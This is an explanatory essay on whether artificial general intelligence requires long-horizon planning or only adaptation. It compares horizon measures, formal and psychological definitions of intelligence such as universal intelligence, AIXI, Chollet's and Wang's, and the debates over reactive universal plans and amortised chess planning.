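# Whether artificial general intelligence needs long-horizon planning or only adaptation

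## What planning, adaptation and horizon mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most of the intellectual work that people do, including work it was not prepared for. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam, and may do it better than any human. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition of AGI, and one point of disagreement is whether it requires planning over long periods. Some expect general AI to pursue distant goals through many steps that build on one another, while narrow systems respond to their immediate situation. Others regard adaptation, the ability to cope with the unfamiliar, as the core of general intelligence. Some also think the dispute matters less than it seems, because AI that handles only short tasks could still severely disrupt firms, markets and governments.

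People ask a similar question about whether governments and companies should prepare for advanced AI or adapt once disruption comes. That is a separate question, because a government might need years to prepare for AI systems that do no planning. The question of what AI systems must be able to do comes first, since sensible preparation depends on the answer.

### Policies, world models and plans

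In AI research, an agent is a system that takes actions and observes the results. Its policy is whatever determines its next action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes a policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action *a* given the task *g* and the history *h* of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The agent often doesn't need the history, since the current state is enough if it knows its environment and can observe the environment's full state. For example, a thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees needs only the current temperature. The thermostat has a reactive policy, which is a fixed rule that maps the current situation to an action. The system doesn't consider future steps when it applies the rule.

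Planning means choosing actions by using a model of the world to predict where sequences of actions would lead. A chess program plans when it simulates moves and replies before making a move. For this it needs a world model, an internal predictor of what follows from an action in a given state. Programmers can supply that model in chess because the rules fix what every move does. In most other settings, the system has to learn it. Zhu points out that researchers also apply the term "world model" to video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Planning requires a model whose predictions change with the action, and not all of these have that feature.

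Adaptation means changing behaviour in response to feedback or a changed environment. *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, a survey by Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), covers many ways of doing this with language models, from retraining the model to rewriting its instructions or giving it a memory and a library of reusable skills. So a model whose parameters never change can still be part of a system that adapts.

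The rest of such a system is the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies memory, tools, task lists and retries. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 papers, reports a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks with a better scaffold. So when an AI product follows a plan through a day's work, the plan may be stored in a task list outside the model.

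### A shop whose supplier fails

Imagine a shop that sells ten bags of coffee a day. Its only supplier delivers two days after each order. Then the supplier goes bankrupt, and the shop needs three weeks to find another and open an account. The new supplier takes nine days to deliver.

A reactive system reorders when the stock runs out. It keeps following this rule after the switch to a new supplier, even though the shelf now stays empty for nine days each time instead of two.

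An adaptive system has the same three-week gap and slow first delivery. It then has a record of the new supplier's delay, so from then on it reorders when 90 bags remain, which keeps the shelf full.

A planner starts earlier, while the first supplier is still delivering on time. Its world model includes the facts that suppliers sometimes fail and that opening an account with another one takes three weeks. If the supplier failed when the shop had five days' stock left, the shop would run out of coffee 16 days before it could order elsewhere, and would then have to wait for delivery. The planner weighs those lost sales against the small cost of a second account and opens one. Unlike the adaptive system, which changes nothing until a failure happens, the planner can act on a failure it has only modelled.

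The planner can still do badly when its model is wrong. Suppose the second supplier promised delivery in two days, so the planner reorders when 20 bags are left. If deliveries take nine days, the shelf is empty for a week in every cycle, and a planner that keeps to its original plan now does worse than the adaptive system. A good planner corrects the delivery time in its model and recalculates its orders. Revising a plan during execution when events depart from it is called replanning.

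Engineers use the same idea in a standard technique called model predictive control. As Zhu describes it, the controller works out a sequence of actions up to some limit, carries out only the first, takes in new information and then solves the problem again. It therefore both plans and responds to feedback at every step. Jiang and colleagues similarly distinguish static planning, which breaks a task down without external feedback, from dynamic planning, which revises the breakdown as results come in.

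Planning can also help adaptation. A shop could plan a small trial order with a second supplier to find out how long delivery takes, so that it can adapt sooner. Since planning and adaptation can support each other, the disagreement is over how much a general system needs to look ahead in addition to learning from what has already happened.

Planning can be hard to recognise from the outside, so one good decision is weak evidence of whether a system planned. Suppose the shop's owner had once written down the rule "always keep accounts with two suppliers". A purely reactive system that follows this rule handles the bankruptcy as well as the planner does, because the owner did the planning years before. Machine learning has a similar technique called amortised planning, in which developers train a network on the results of search so that it gives good actions without searching. A system can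 also plan without showing it. In latent planning, a language model plans in its internal activations without writing any of the plan in its text.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which language models ran a simulated vending-machine business, similar to this shop. Every model had some runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in repeated loops. Forgetting an order is a memory failure and misreading a schedule is a mistake about the present, so neither shows that the model failed to look ahead, although either would ruin a plan.

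### Three meanings of "long horizon"

A horizon is how far ahead a task or goal reaches. Writers measure it in at least three ways, and a task can be long by one measure and short by another.

The first measure is human working time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. It is not the length of time an AI system can run by itself. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and adds that AI agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. It also reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for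 software work, so a single figure does not describe a model's abilities in general.

A forum post, *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, objects that time is a poor guide to difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's feat three-fifths as hard. This is a good objection to using human time as a universal scale, but a weaker one to using it to compare tasks within one kind of work, such as programming.

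Other researchers measure horizon by counting dependent steps. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires, whichever system attempts it. They distinguish this from long context (how much text a model can attend to at once) and long-term memory (whether information survives from one step or session to the next). *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter count, the fewest effective actions an optimal policy would need to finish the task. By that count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, from the search to the checkout, so it is a short task even for an agent that takes 50 because it keeps failing.

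The steps also have to depend on one another. In the business tasks of *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), later activities use the outputs of earlier activities and the changes that those earlier activities made to shared records. When the dependence comes from sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, the number of sub-goals is the goal depth. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) gives a simple example from ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for testing agents, in which the agent must focus on a living thing and then move it to an orange box in the kitchen. This may take many actions, but the task description contains only two ordered sub-goals.

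The remaining measure is the delay before feedback. It matters most in learning, where a system has to work out which past action to credit for a result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates two reasons for a late result. Sometimes success requires further actions, as when an agent picks up a key that is worth nothing until it opens a door. In other cases the outcome appears late, but nothing the agent does in the meantime affects it much. Only the first kind of delay involves a long chain of dependent steps.

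*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) measures the delay as the credit assignment length, the smallest *n* for which the best present action earns strictly more total reward over the next *n* steps than any alternative. The shop's second account comes out ahead only after the first supplier has failed. Until then it costs money and earns nothing, so a system that judged its choices by the following week's takings would never open it.

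Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a related quantity to estimate how much computation training "transformative" AI would take, meaning AI with a very large effect on the world. The quantity is roughly how much experience a system must go through before it is possible to tell during training whether a change made it better. Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Customer-service calls are near the short end of that range, because a call lasts minutes and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. An AI that handles such calls is a short-horizon system, one that reaches its goals, and can be judged on them, within one bounded task.

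The table compares four tasks. The first and last come from METR. METR counts the mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up.

| Task | Human working time | Dependent steps | Delay before feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems | 1,000 hours in all | None between problems | Short, with an answer key |
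| Buying headphones online | Minutes | Eight | Minutes |
| Buying a 20-year bond and holding it | Minutes | Very few | 20 years |
| Debugging a complex system | Hours or more | Many, as each fix reveals new problems | Short, after each test |

All three measures describe tasks, not how a system completes them. A driver who follows signposts across a continent makes hundreds of turns in the right order without planning any of them. Choosing between two doors, one of which locks behind you, may require a plan even though it involves only two or three steps. Success on long tasks is evidence of planning only when the next step is not obvious from the current situation.

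### Four claims about planning and general AI

Someone who believes that AGI needs long-horizon planning may mean any of these:

- Planning is part of what "general" means.
- No system could be general without it.
- Planning is what present systems lack.
- Planning is what would make general AI dangerous.

The claim about meaning is a matter of definition, so no experiment can settle it. Zhu, for instance, defines a generalist agent as one that performs diverse tasks across environments and adapts its behaviour to new situations. This definition does not mention planning, but Zhu then writes the agent's objective as the total reward over a series of steps, averaged across environments and tasks. An agent that ignored later consequences would score badly wherever they mattered, so the objective rewards foresight without requiring any particular way of achieving it.

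A single system that everyone accepts as general and that never looks ahead when it acts would show that generality is possible without planning. Developers can already train policies directly from experience without building an explicit world model, but Zhu adds that a policy often has to capture something of how the environment works to make effective decisions. People would therefore argue about whether a system presented as general without planning was planning in some hidden way.

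Which abilities current systems lack is an empirical question, and the answer changes quickly. Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. As the tasks grew longer, planning and memory errors became the dominant causes of failure. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Jiang and colleagues list "shallow long-horizon planning" among the limits of current agents, but they also list poor performance in unfamiliar environments, which is a shortfall in adaptation. Even a lasting weakness in planning would not make planning necessary for generality, just as a weakness in using a mouse would not make mouse use necessary.

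The claim about danger is logically independent of the others. A narrow system might plan far ahead towards a harmful end, and a general one might only do bounded tasks. A system can also have large effects without long-range plans. Cotra thought it likely that networks trained only on short-horizon problems could automate, or make far more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people did in 2020. People who think that AGI is possible without long-range planning, and that such planning is the main source of danger, have a reason to try to build general systems without it. Those who think that generality requires planning will expect that attempt to fail.

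## How definitions of general intelligence treat planning and adaptation

The case that general intelligence requires planning often starts from the work that designers do for narrow systems and could not do for a general one. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The designers of a narrow system fix its goal and its environment, and so do the planning for it.
2. A general system has to pursue open-ended goals in environments that its designers did not foresee.
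3. Nobody has broken those goals into steps, so the system must find its own sub-goals.
4. Finding good sub-goals requires predicting what they would lead to.
5. A general system therefore needs foresight.

Premise 1 fits the thermostat, whose engineers worked out beforehand how heating affects a room. It is less clear whether the premise fits more capable narrow systems.

Premise 2 conflates breadth with open-endedness. An assistant that could answer any ten-minute question in law, medicine or plumbing would have great breadth, but none of its goals would be open-ended. Only some definitions of general intelligence would cover it.

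Premise 3 does not account for the possibility that a person or a scaffold supplies the system's sub-goals. A manager divides a project among junior staff in much the same way, and nobody calls the staff narrow for that reason. The premise is more convincing if a general system must also be able to set the sub-goals itself.

Premise 4 is the weakest, because a system can also find sub-goals by trial and error or follow habits that worked before. Trial and error works when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, and habits work when the new situation resembles old ones. Neither helps much with an unfamiliar decision that is hard to reverse, such as signing a ten-year lease in a country where the firm has never traded. A general system would sometimes face decisions like that, so the argument supports a need for some planning, but it doesn't show how far ahead the system must look.

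### Narrow systems that plan

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined around 200 million positions a second. Its designers gave it the rules, the aim and a method for scoring positions, but it chose its own moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned to judge positions in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and used that judgement to guide a search through future moves. Car navigation software compares routes on a stored map and can find the quickest way across a continent, through hundreds of junctions. Measured in dependent steps, the planning horizon for such a route is longer than for most office tasks.

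All three systems plan, but none of them is general. Premise 1 is therefore false as stated, and planning cannot be what separates general systems from narrow ones, though every general system may still need it.

The designers of these systems supplied the model. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. Deep Blue could search just as deeply after the change, but it would be searching the wrong game. It can't acquire a new model on its own, which would be a form of adaptation.

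This suggests a better version of premise 1, in which a narrow system plans with a model its designers supply, while a general system must learn its own. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, shows that this does not quite separate the two, because it learned its own model of each game and planned with it, but DeepMind trained it separately for each one. The remaining candidate for a mark of generality is planning with a learned model in open domains, where nobody has listed the possible actions or the facts that might matter. For example, the owner of a coffee shop could respond to a failed supplier by selling tea, borrowing stock from a rival or closing for a holiday. A system that plans among such options also has to adapt its model as it discovers them, so this candidate gives no reason to choose between planning and adaptation.

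### Definitions that reward foresight

Legg and Hutter's informal definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula for what they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, described by the probability of each action it might take after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
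- μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. The agent's goal is to collect reward, so the environment also defines the task.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
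- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, the weighted total across all environments.

For planning, the most important part of a definition is how it treats time. Researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying them by a number γ, below 1, for each step of delay. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it comes ten steps later and about 0.004 if it comes a hundred steps later, which gives the agent an effective horizon of about 20 steps. Legg and Hutter rejected any such fixed limit because for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.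 They considered a discount under which an agent looks further ahead as it gets older, but chose to cap the total reward instead. As a result, an environment that gives no reward for a thousand steps and then a reward of 1 counts as much as an equally simple one that gives a reward of 1 immediately.

"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares how several agents would score on its measure of intelligence. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple learner scores higher. It keeps a table of which actions earned the most reward after each observation, picks the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It looks no further ahead than the next reward, but it still does better than Deep Blue because nearly every environment has some simple pattern that it can exploit.

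The next agents remember more of the past, and one of them also looks ahead. Legg and Hutter illustrate the benefit of looking ahead with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down on the next turn. Over two turns, climbing and sliding yields about five times as much reward as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, except for occasional random climbs, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs. Legg and Hutter conclude that the second agent has more universal intelligence.

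By this measure, basic adaptation across many environments scores higher than deep planning in one, and adding a little foresight to the adaptive agent raises its score further. These comparisons are informal, because nobody can calculate the scores without an exact value for K, which no program can compute. They also do not show that an agent must plan to score well, since a reactive rule that always climbs would score just as well on the slide as an agent that looks two turns ahead. Legg and Hutter say that they do not care how an agent works inside. They regard planning as one of several capacities that can produce intelligent behaviour, so under their definition an agent can score well by any method that achieves the results of foresight.

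The agent with the highest possible score, however, does plan. Hutter had already defined this theoretical agent, which he called AIXI. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives more weight to shorter programs.
2. It uses those programs to predict what could follow each available action, what it could best do after that, and so on up to a horizon.
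3. It averages the total reward across these possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total.
4. It uses the new observation to rule out programs that do not fit, and starts again.

*2006* (2007), a history of AI, describes AIXI as finding the action sequence with the most predicted reward up to the horizon, then taking its first action. As in model predictive control, AIXI adapts its model and revises its plan at every step. It also explores without needing a special rule. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that actions which reduce AIXI's uncertainty help it get more reward later, so the calculation already gives them a high value.

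AIXI's definition leaves open how far ahead a general system should look, so someone has to specify its horizon or discount rate. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an introduction to the theory, discusses this choice as "the horizon problem". AIXI is also impossible to build. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls its actions "limit-computable", which means that a program could produce guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but nobody could be sure when they had settled. Even without that difficulty, the search would be impractically large. With only two possible actions and two possible observations per step, looking ten steps ahead means comparing about a million futures, and looking twenty steps ahead means comparing about a trillion. A system with limited computing power might do better to search less and learn more, so AIXI's exhaustive planning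 is weak evidence about what a real general system would do.

The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Legg and Hutter accept that measuring program length in a different programming language can change how agents rank. The weights determine how much environments with delayed rewards contribute to the score, so the value of foresight under this definition depends partly on a technical choice with no agreed answer.

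In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design for intelligent machines with separate modes for reacting and planning. In the reactive mode, a policy produces an action directly. In the planning mode, the system proposes a sequence of actions, uses a world model to predict the resulting states, estimates how bad those states would be, and adjusts the sequence until the predicted outcome is acceptable. It then carries out the start of the sequence and plans again, as AIXI does.

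LeCun's design also uses the results of planning to train the reactive policy, which is amortised planning. The system can plan a task when it is new and later perform it reactively, much as a driver who once had to think through a roundabout can, with experience, go round it while talking to a passenger. The distinction between planning and reacting therefore applies to how a system handles a particular task at a particular time, and a system that can plan might not do so when tested on familiar tasks.

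### Definitions centred on adaptation

Psychologists have tended to put adaptation first. Legg and Hutter begin their survey of human intelligence with ten definitions, five of which refer to adapting or adjusting to one's surroundings. None of the ten mentions planning by name. A later entry, a statement signed by 52 experts, lists planning alongside reasoning, abstract thought and learning from experience.

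Since the 1990s, the AI researcher Pei Wang has argued for defining machine intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, an intelligent system has limited computing power, must respond in real time and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. AIXI does not meet this definition because it has unlimited time to consider every possible future.

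Legg and Hutter object that Wang's condition about limited resources is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, a definition does not need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. This is a fair objection to using efficiency as a test of intelligence. But Wang's condition is useful for deciding how an intelligent system should work, because planning ahead takes time. A shop owner with a queue at the counter has to stop comparing suppliers and serve customers. Under Wang's definition, planning is one possible use of limited time, and a system that planned too much would adapt badly.

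François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of tests, defines intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. His measure accounts for how much knowledge the system started with, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks are from those it had met before. He chose this measure because developers can produce skill at almost any single task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself to master chess, so its strength at chess alone is weak evidence of its intelligence in Chollet's sense.

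Chollet's definition does not include planning, but planning can improve a system's score to the extent that it reduces the experience the system needs to become skilled. A system that knows how its environment works can reject a bad move by predicting its result, instead of having to try the move and lose. A system that picked up good habits from very few examples would score just as well without planning.

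Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, goes further and treats adaptation as a separate stage of development between narrow and general AI. Kriuk's criterion is that the system performs competitively on a diverse set of tasks and has no hyperparameters for people to set. Hyperparameters are the choices that developers make around the learning process, such as the size of a network or how much it changes after each example. The scheme has four stages:

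- Narrow systems leave many of these settings to people.
- Automated systems tune the settings with other algorithms, which have settings of their own.
- Adaptive systems have none left for people to tune.
- General systems also form their own goals.

Kriuk argues that making models larger will not be enough to reach the later stages. Large models cover a wide range of tasks, but people still choose their prompts and decide how to fine-tune them, and the models do not change their own structure when a problem calls for it. Kriuk counts choosing a prompt template as setting a hyperparameter. This very broad use of the term makes the criterion hard to meet, even for a system that adapts well once told what to do. Kriuk agrees that no system without hyperparameters exists today.

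Forming goals and planning are different abilities, so the boundary between the adaptive and general stages does not by itself support the argument from open-ended goals. A system could plan years ahead to achieve goals that all come from its users, and another could keep changing its own goals but pursue each of them with fixed reactions. The argument also depends only on the ability to find sub-goals, while Kriuk's final stage requires more.

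A definition of intelligence based on prediction can cover both planning and adaptation. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. A weather model can meet the first condition but fail the second, because it can make excellent forecasts without using them. On this view, a planner is intelligent because it uses predictions to choose its actions, and an adaptive system is intelligent if its corrections lead to better predictions and it benefits from them. Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in treating such definitions as more or less satisfactory for science, with no clear sense in which one is correct. This is a reason to doubt that a definition will settle whether general systems must plan.

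### Definitions based on human ability

Another approach is to list what people can do and test AI against the list. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list from a leading psychological theory of human abilities and divide it into ten categories worth 10% each, with 100% meaning AGI. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

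"A Definition of AGI" gives planning and adaptation 1% each of its total AGI score. Both come under "on-the-spot reasoning", which also includes induction (4%), deduction (2%) and understanding other people's minds (2%). GPT-5 scored 1% for planning and 0% for adaptation.

The tests for these two points are narrow. To earn the planning point, a system must score at least 90% on two benchmarks. One involves stacking blocks in the right order. The other, Natural Plan, includes problems such as arranging a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and only London has direct flights to both other cities, so London must come second and Bucharest last. The stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two travel days counts towards two cities. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on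 7 to 10 and Bucharest on 10 to 14. The problem requires some foresight, but it includes all the necessary facts and nothing changes during the trip.

Hendrycks and colleagues test adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the subject sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning, and the subject has to notice and find the new one. A system gets the point for adaptation if it makes fewer than 15 errors, subject to checks that it has not memorised the test. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar interactive games.

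Other categories also draw on planning. The clearest case is spatial scanning, worth 1% under visual processing, which includes finding a path through a maze. One fluency task involves finding as many paths as possible between two points without any path crossing itself, and a well-organised essay or a long mathematics problem may also need a plan. Remembering and applying a procedure is different because someone else has already chosen the steps. The rest of the list supports adaptation more than planning. Long-term memory storage, worth 10%, covers learning new information and still using it days later. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it.

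Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100%, so a system must pass the planning tests to qualify, even though planning and spatial scanning together contribute only 2% of the total. They warn that the total can hide such gaps and recommend reporting the scores for each ability. For example, a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. The definition requires a general system to solve short planning problems, but not to carry out a plan for weeks while conditions change.

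Google DeepMind's definition also includes planning among the abilities of a general system. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, DeepMind's researchers grade AI against skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent AGI" has to beat half of those adults and "expert AGI" 90% of them. The tasks include metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking. Todd gives planning and self-evaluation as examples.

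*Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, grades systems by how long their tasks take, which neither of these lists does. It calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do them. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects and answer simple factual questions. A one-hour AGI would have to complete exams and many individual office tasks. A one-month AGI would have to carry out medium-term plans, such as founding a company. The ten-minute assistant for law, medicine and plumbing would therefore meet much of the standard for a ten-minute AGI, even if it had no long-term goals.

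Planning becomes more important as t increases on Ngo's scale, and no single value of t marks where it starts. The scale measures human working time rather than how far ahead a decision reaches. An expert might draft a plan for a ten-year project in an afternoon, so a one-day AGI would need to make some very long-range plans, though it might not be able to carry them out. Ngo also argues that people can almost always divide projects longer than a year into parts that do not require knowledge of the whole. If so, a system would not need an unlimited horizon to do nearly all human work, although someone or something would still have to divide the projects.

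METR's time horizon uses the same unit as t-AGI but is less demanding, because it covers only a particular set of tasks, many of them in software. A model with a one-day time horizon on those tasks would also have to beat most experts at most other cognitive work to count as a one-day AGI.

| Definition | What would count as crossing from reaction to planning | Could a system qualify without planning? |
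|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No separate crossing, as only the rewards matter | Yes, if rules or habits earn enough reward |
| AIXI | Comparing possible futures beyond the next reward | No |
| LeCun's two modes | Using a world model to compare action sequences before acting | Only for tasks it can already do reactively |
| Wang's adaptation with insufficient resources | No separate crossing, as planning is one use of limited time | Yes |
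| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | No separate crossing, but planning helps if it saves experience | Yes, in principle |
| Artificial adaptive intelligence | None, as the next boundary is forming goals | Yes |
| The ten-category AGI score | At least 90% on both planning benchmarks | No, although it could score 98% |
| DeepMind's levels | Matching skilled adults on tasks that include planning | Unlikely, as planning is among the tasks |
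| t-AGI | No fixed point, as longer tasks call for more planning | Probably, when t is very short |

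## What a planner can do that a reactive policy cannot

Several definitions of general intelligence would let a system qualify without planning, as long as its actions worked. Mathematics partly supports this, because in a large class of problems a reactive policy can do as well as the best possible planner.

These problems are fully observed Markov decision processes with a fixed goal. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If the agent can always see the current state, some optimal policy depends on that state alone.

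To see why, let V(s) stand for the most reward that any agent could expect to collect from state *s* onwards. The past cannot affect what comes next, so V(s) is the same however the agent reached *s*. It satisfies this equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, the sum covers every possible *s′*, and γ discounts later rewards. The best action maximizes the expression in brackets, which does not depend on the past. A designer who knows the probabilities can therefore work out the best action for every state in advance and store the results in a table. An agent that only looks up the current state in it will earn as much as a planner with a perfect model and unlimited time. The coffee shop's rule of always keeping accounts with two suppliers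 could come from such a table.

The result holds only under certain conditions. Zhu points out that an agent with a deadline may also need to know how much time is left. An agent that doesn't know how its environment works can learn from past results, so its history is useful even when it can see the whole state. The shop, for example, doesn't know how long its new supplier takes to deliver until it has seen some deliveries.

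The agent may also be unable to see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example that works like two identical corridors, where the agent must turn left in the first and right in the second to get out. A fixed rule based on what the agent sees makes the same turn in both and never gets out. An agent that turns at random eventually gets out, and so would one that remembered it had already turned left. Neither looks ahead, so a failure of simple reactions does not always call for planning.

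### The dispute over universal plans

A lookup table of actions may be too big to build even if it exists in theory. AI researchers argued about this in the late 1980s, after Marcel Schoppers (1987) proposed "universal plans" for robots in unpredictable surroundings. A universal plan gives an action for every situation the robot could be in. As *On the Size of Reactive Plans* explains, a classical planner generates a sequence of actions leading to the goal, whereas a universal plan determines each action from the current state. Schoppers imagined a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocked them down. A fixed sequence of moves fails once the baby interferes, but a robot with a universal plan can look at the new arrangement and carry on.

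Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that such tables would be far too large. A robot with *n* independent on/off sensors can face 2^n situations. With *a* possible actions, there are (2^a)^(2^n) different universal plans, but at most 16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a) different circuits with *g* logic gates. Small circuits can therefore implement only a tiny fraction of the plans, and a typical plan needs about 2^n gates, or roughly a thousand for 10 sensors and a quadrillion for 50. Limiting the robot to a choice between acting and waiting barely reduces the number of gates needed.

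Ginsberg's example was a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 362,880 possible arrangements, and the plan must cover all of them. He considered chess worse, because the plan must include a reply to every move the opponent could make, and moving one piece by a square can change the best move.

Ginsberg also returned to the example of the baby who keeps moving the blocks. A person in that situation might carry two blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the right choice could depend on whose baby it is. This objection is harder to answer than the one about the table's size, because it concerns responses that nobody thought of when writing the table. But Ginsberg accepted that designers could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations. He concluded that an agent must either replan when something unlikely happens or remain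 limited by decisions its designers made beforehand.

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) pointed out that the counting argument concerns arbitrary functions. By the same argument, vision would be impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have regularities that a much smaller circuit can exploit. Schoppers defended universal plans largely on the same ground, according to *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000).

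To make the point, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of lettered blocks. It has a simulated visual system, which keeps a few markers on points of interest in the scene, and a circuit of 152 gates that moves the markers and the blocks. It works like this:

1. It puts a marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy.
2. It finds another block with the same letter.
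3. It moves anything on top of that block to the table.
4. It adds the block to the new stack.
5. It moves the marker up one block and repeats the process until it reaches the top.

Chapman showed Blockhead solving a problem with 45 blocks. The blocks have about 10^56 possible arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them by ignoring nearly everything it could see. When it needs to clear a block, for example, it doesn't matter which other blocks are on top.

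Blockhead shows that the number of situations does not determine how large a set of reactions must be. It is weaker evidence that reactions can replace planning. Its markers are a form of memory, so it is not purely reactive, and Chapman worked out the stacking method himself. He agreed that many tasks require people to make and use plans, and he conceded that Pengi, an earlier system with the same design, could not handle certain kinds of new situation.

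The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a more sweeping claim in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the proposal that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action without explicit representations of the world. Blockhead partly fits this view, since it looks at the blocks again instead of storing a description of them. But looking reveals only the present. The owner of a firm can observe what a ten-year lease abroad leads to only by signing it and waiting. To judge the lease before signing, the owner needs a model, or at least a rule based on someone else's experience.

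### Chess without search

Chess has since provided a test of Ginsberg's pessimism. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to imitate a chess program that searches. In this approach, called amortised planning, the finished network chooses its moves without searching. Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, credit the approach with grandmaster-level strength.

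Monroe and the Leela team independently developed transformers, aiming for playing strength rather than faithful imitation. One of their networks finds a famous king walk by the grandmaster Nigel Short, which they present as an example of long-term planning. In another position, the network advances a pawn to trap White's rook if White has a pawn on b2, but not if that pawn is missing. Ginsberg had doubted that any circuit of reasonable size could capture such sensitivity to small changes. These networks largely capture it, although they store vastly fewer numbers than there are chess positions.

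Ginsberg allowed for approximate universal plans, which sometimes choose a poor action. He thought they would suit video games and walking but be too restrictive for tasks that require thought, which he defined as tasks where more mental effort brings better results. He was too pessimistic about chess, but a network that picks its move in a single pass still cannot spend longer on a difficult position.

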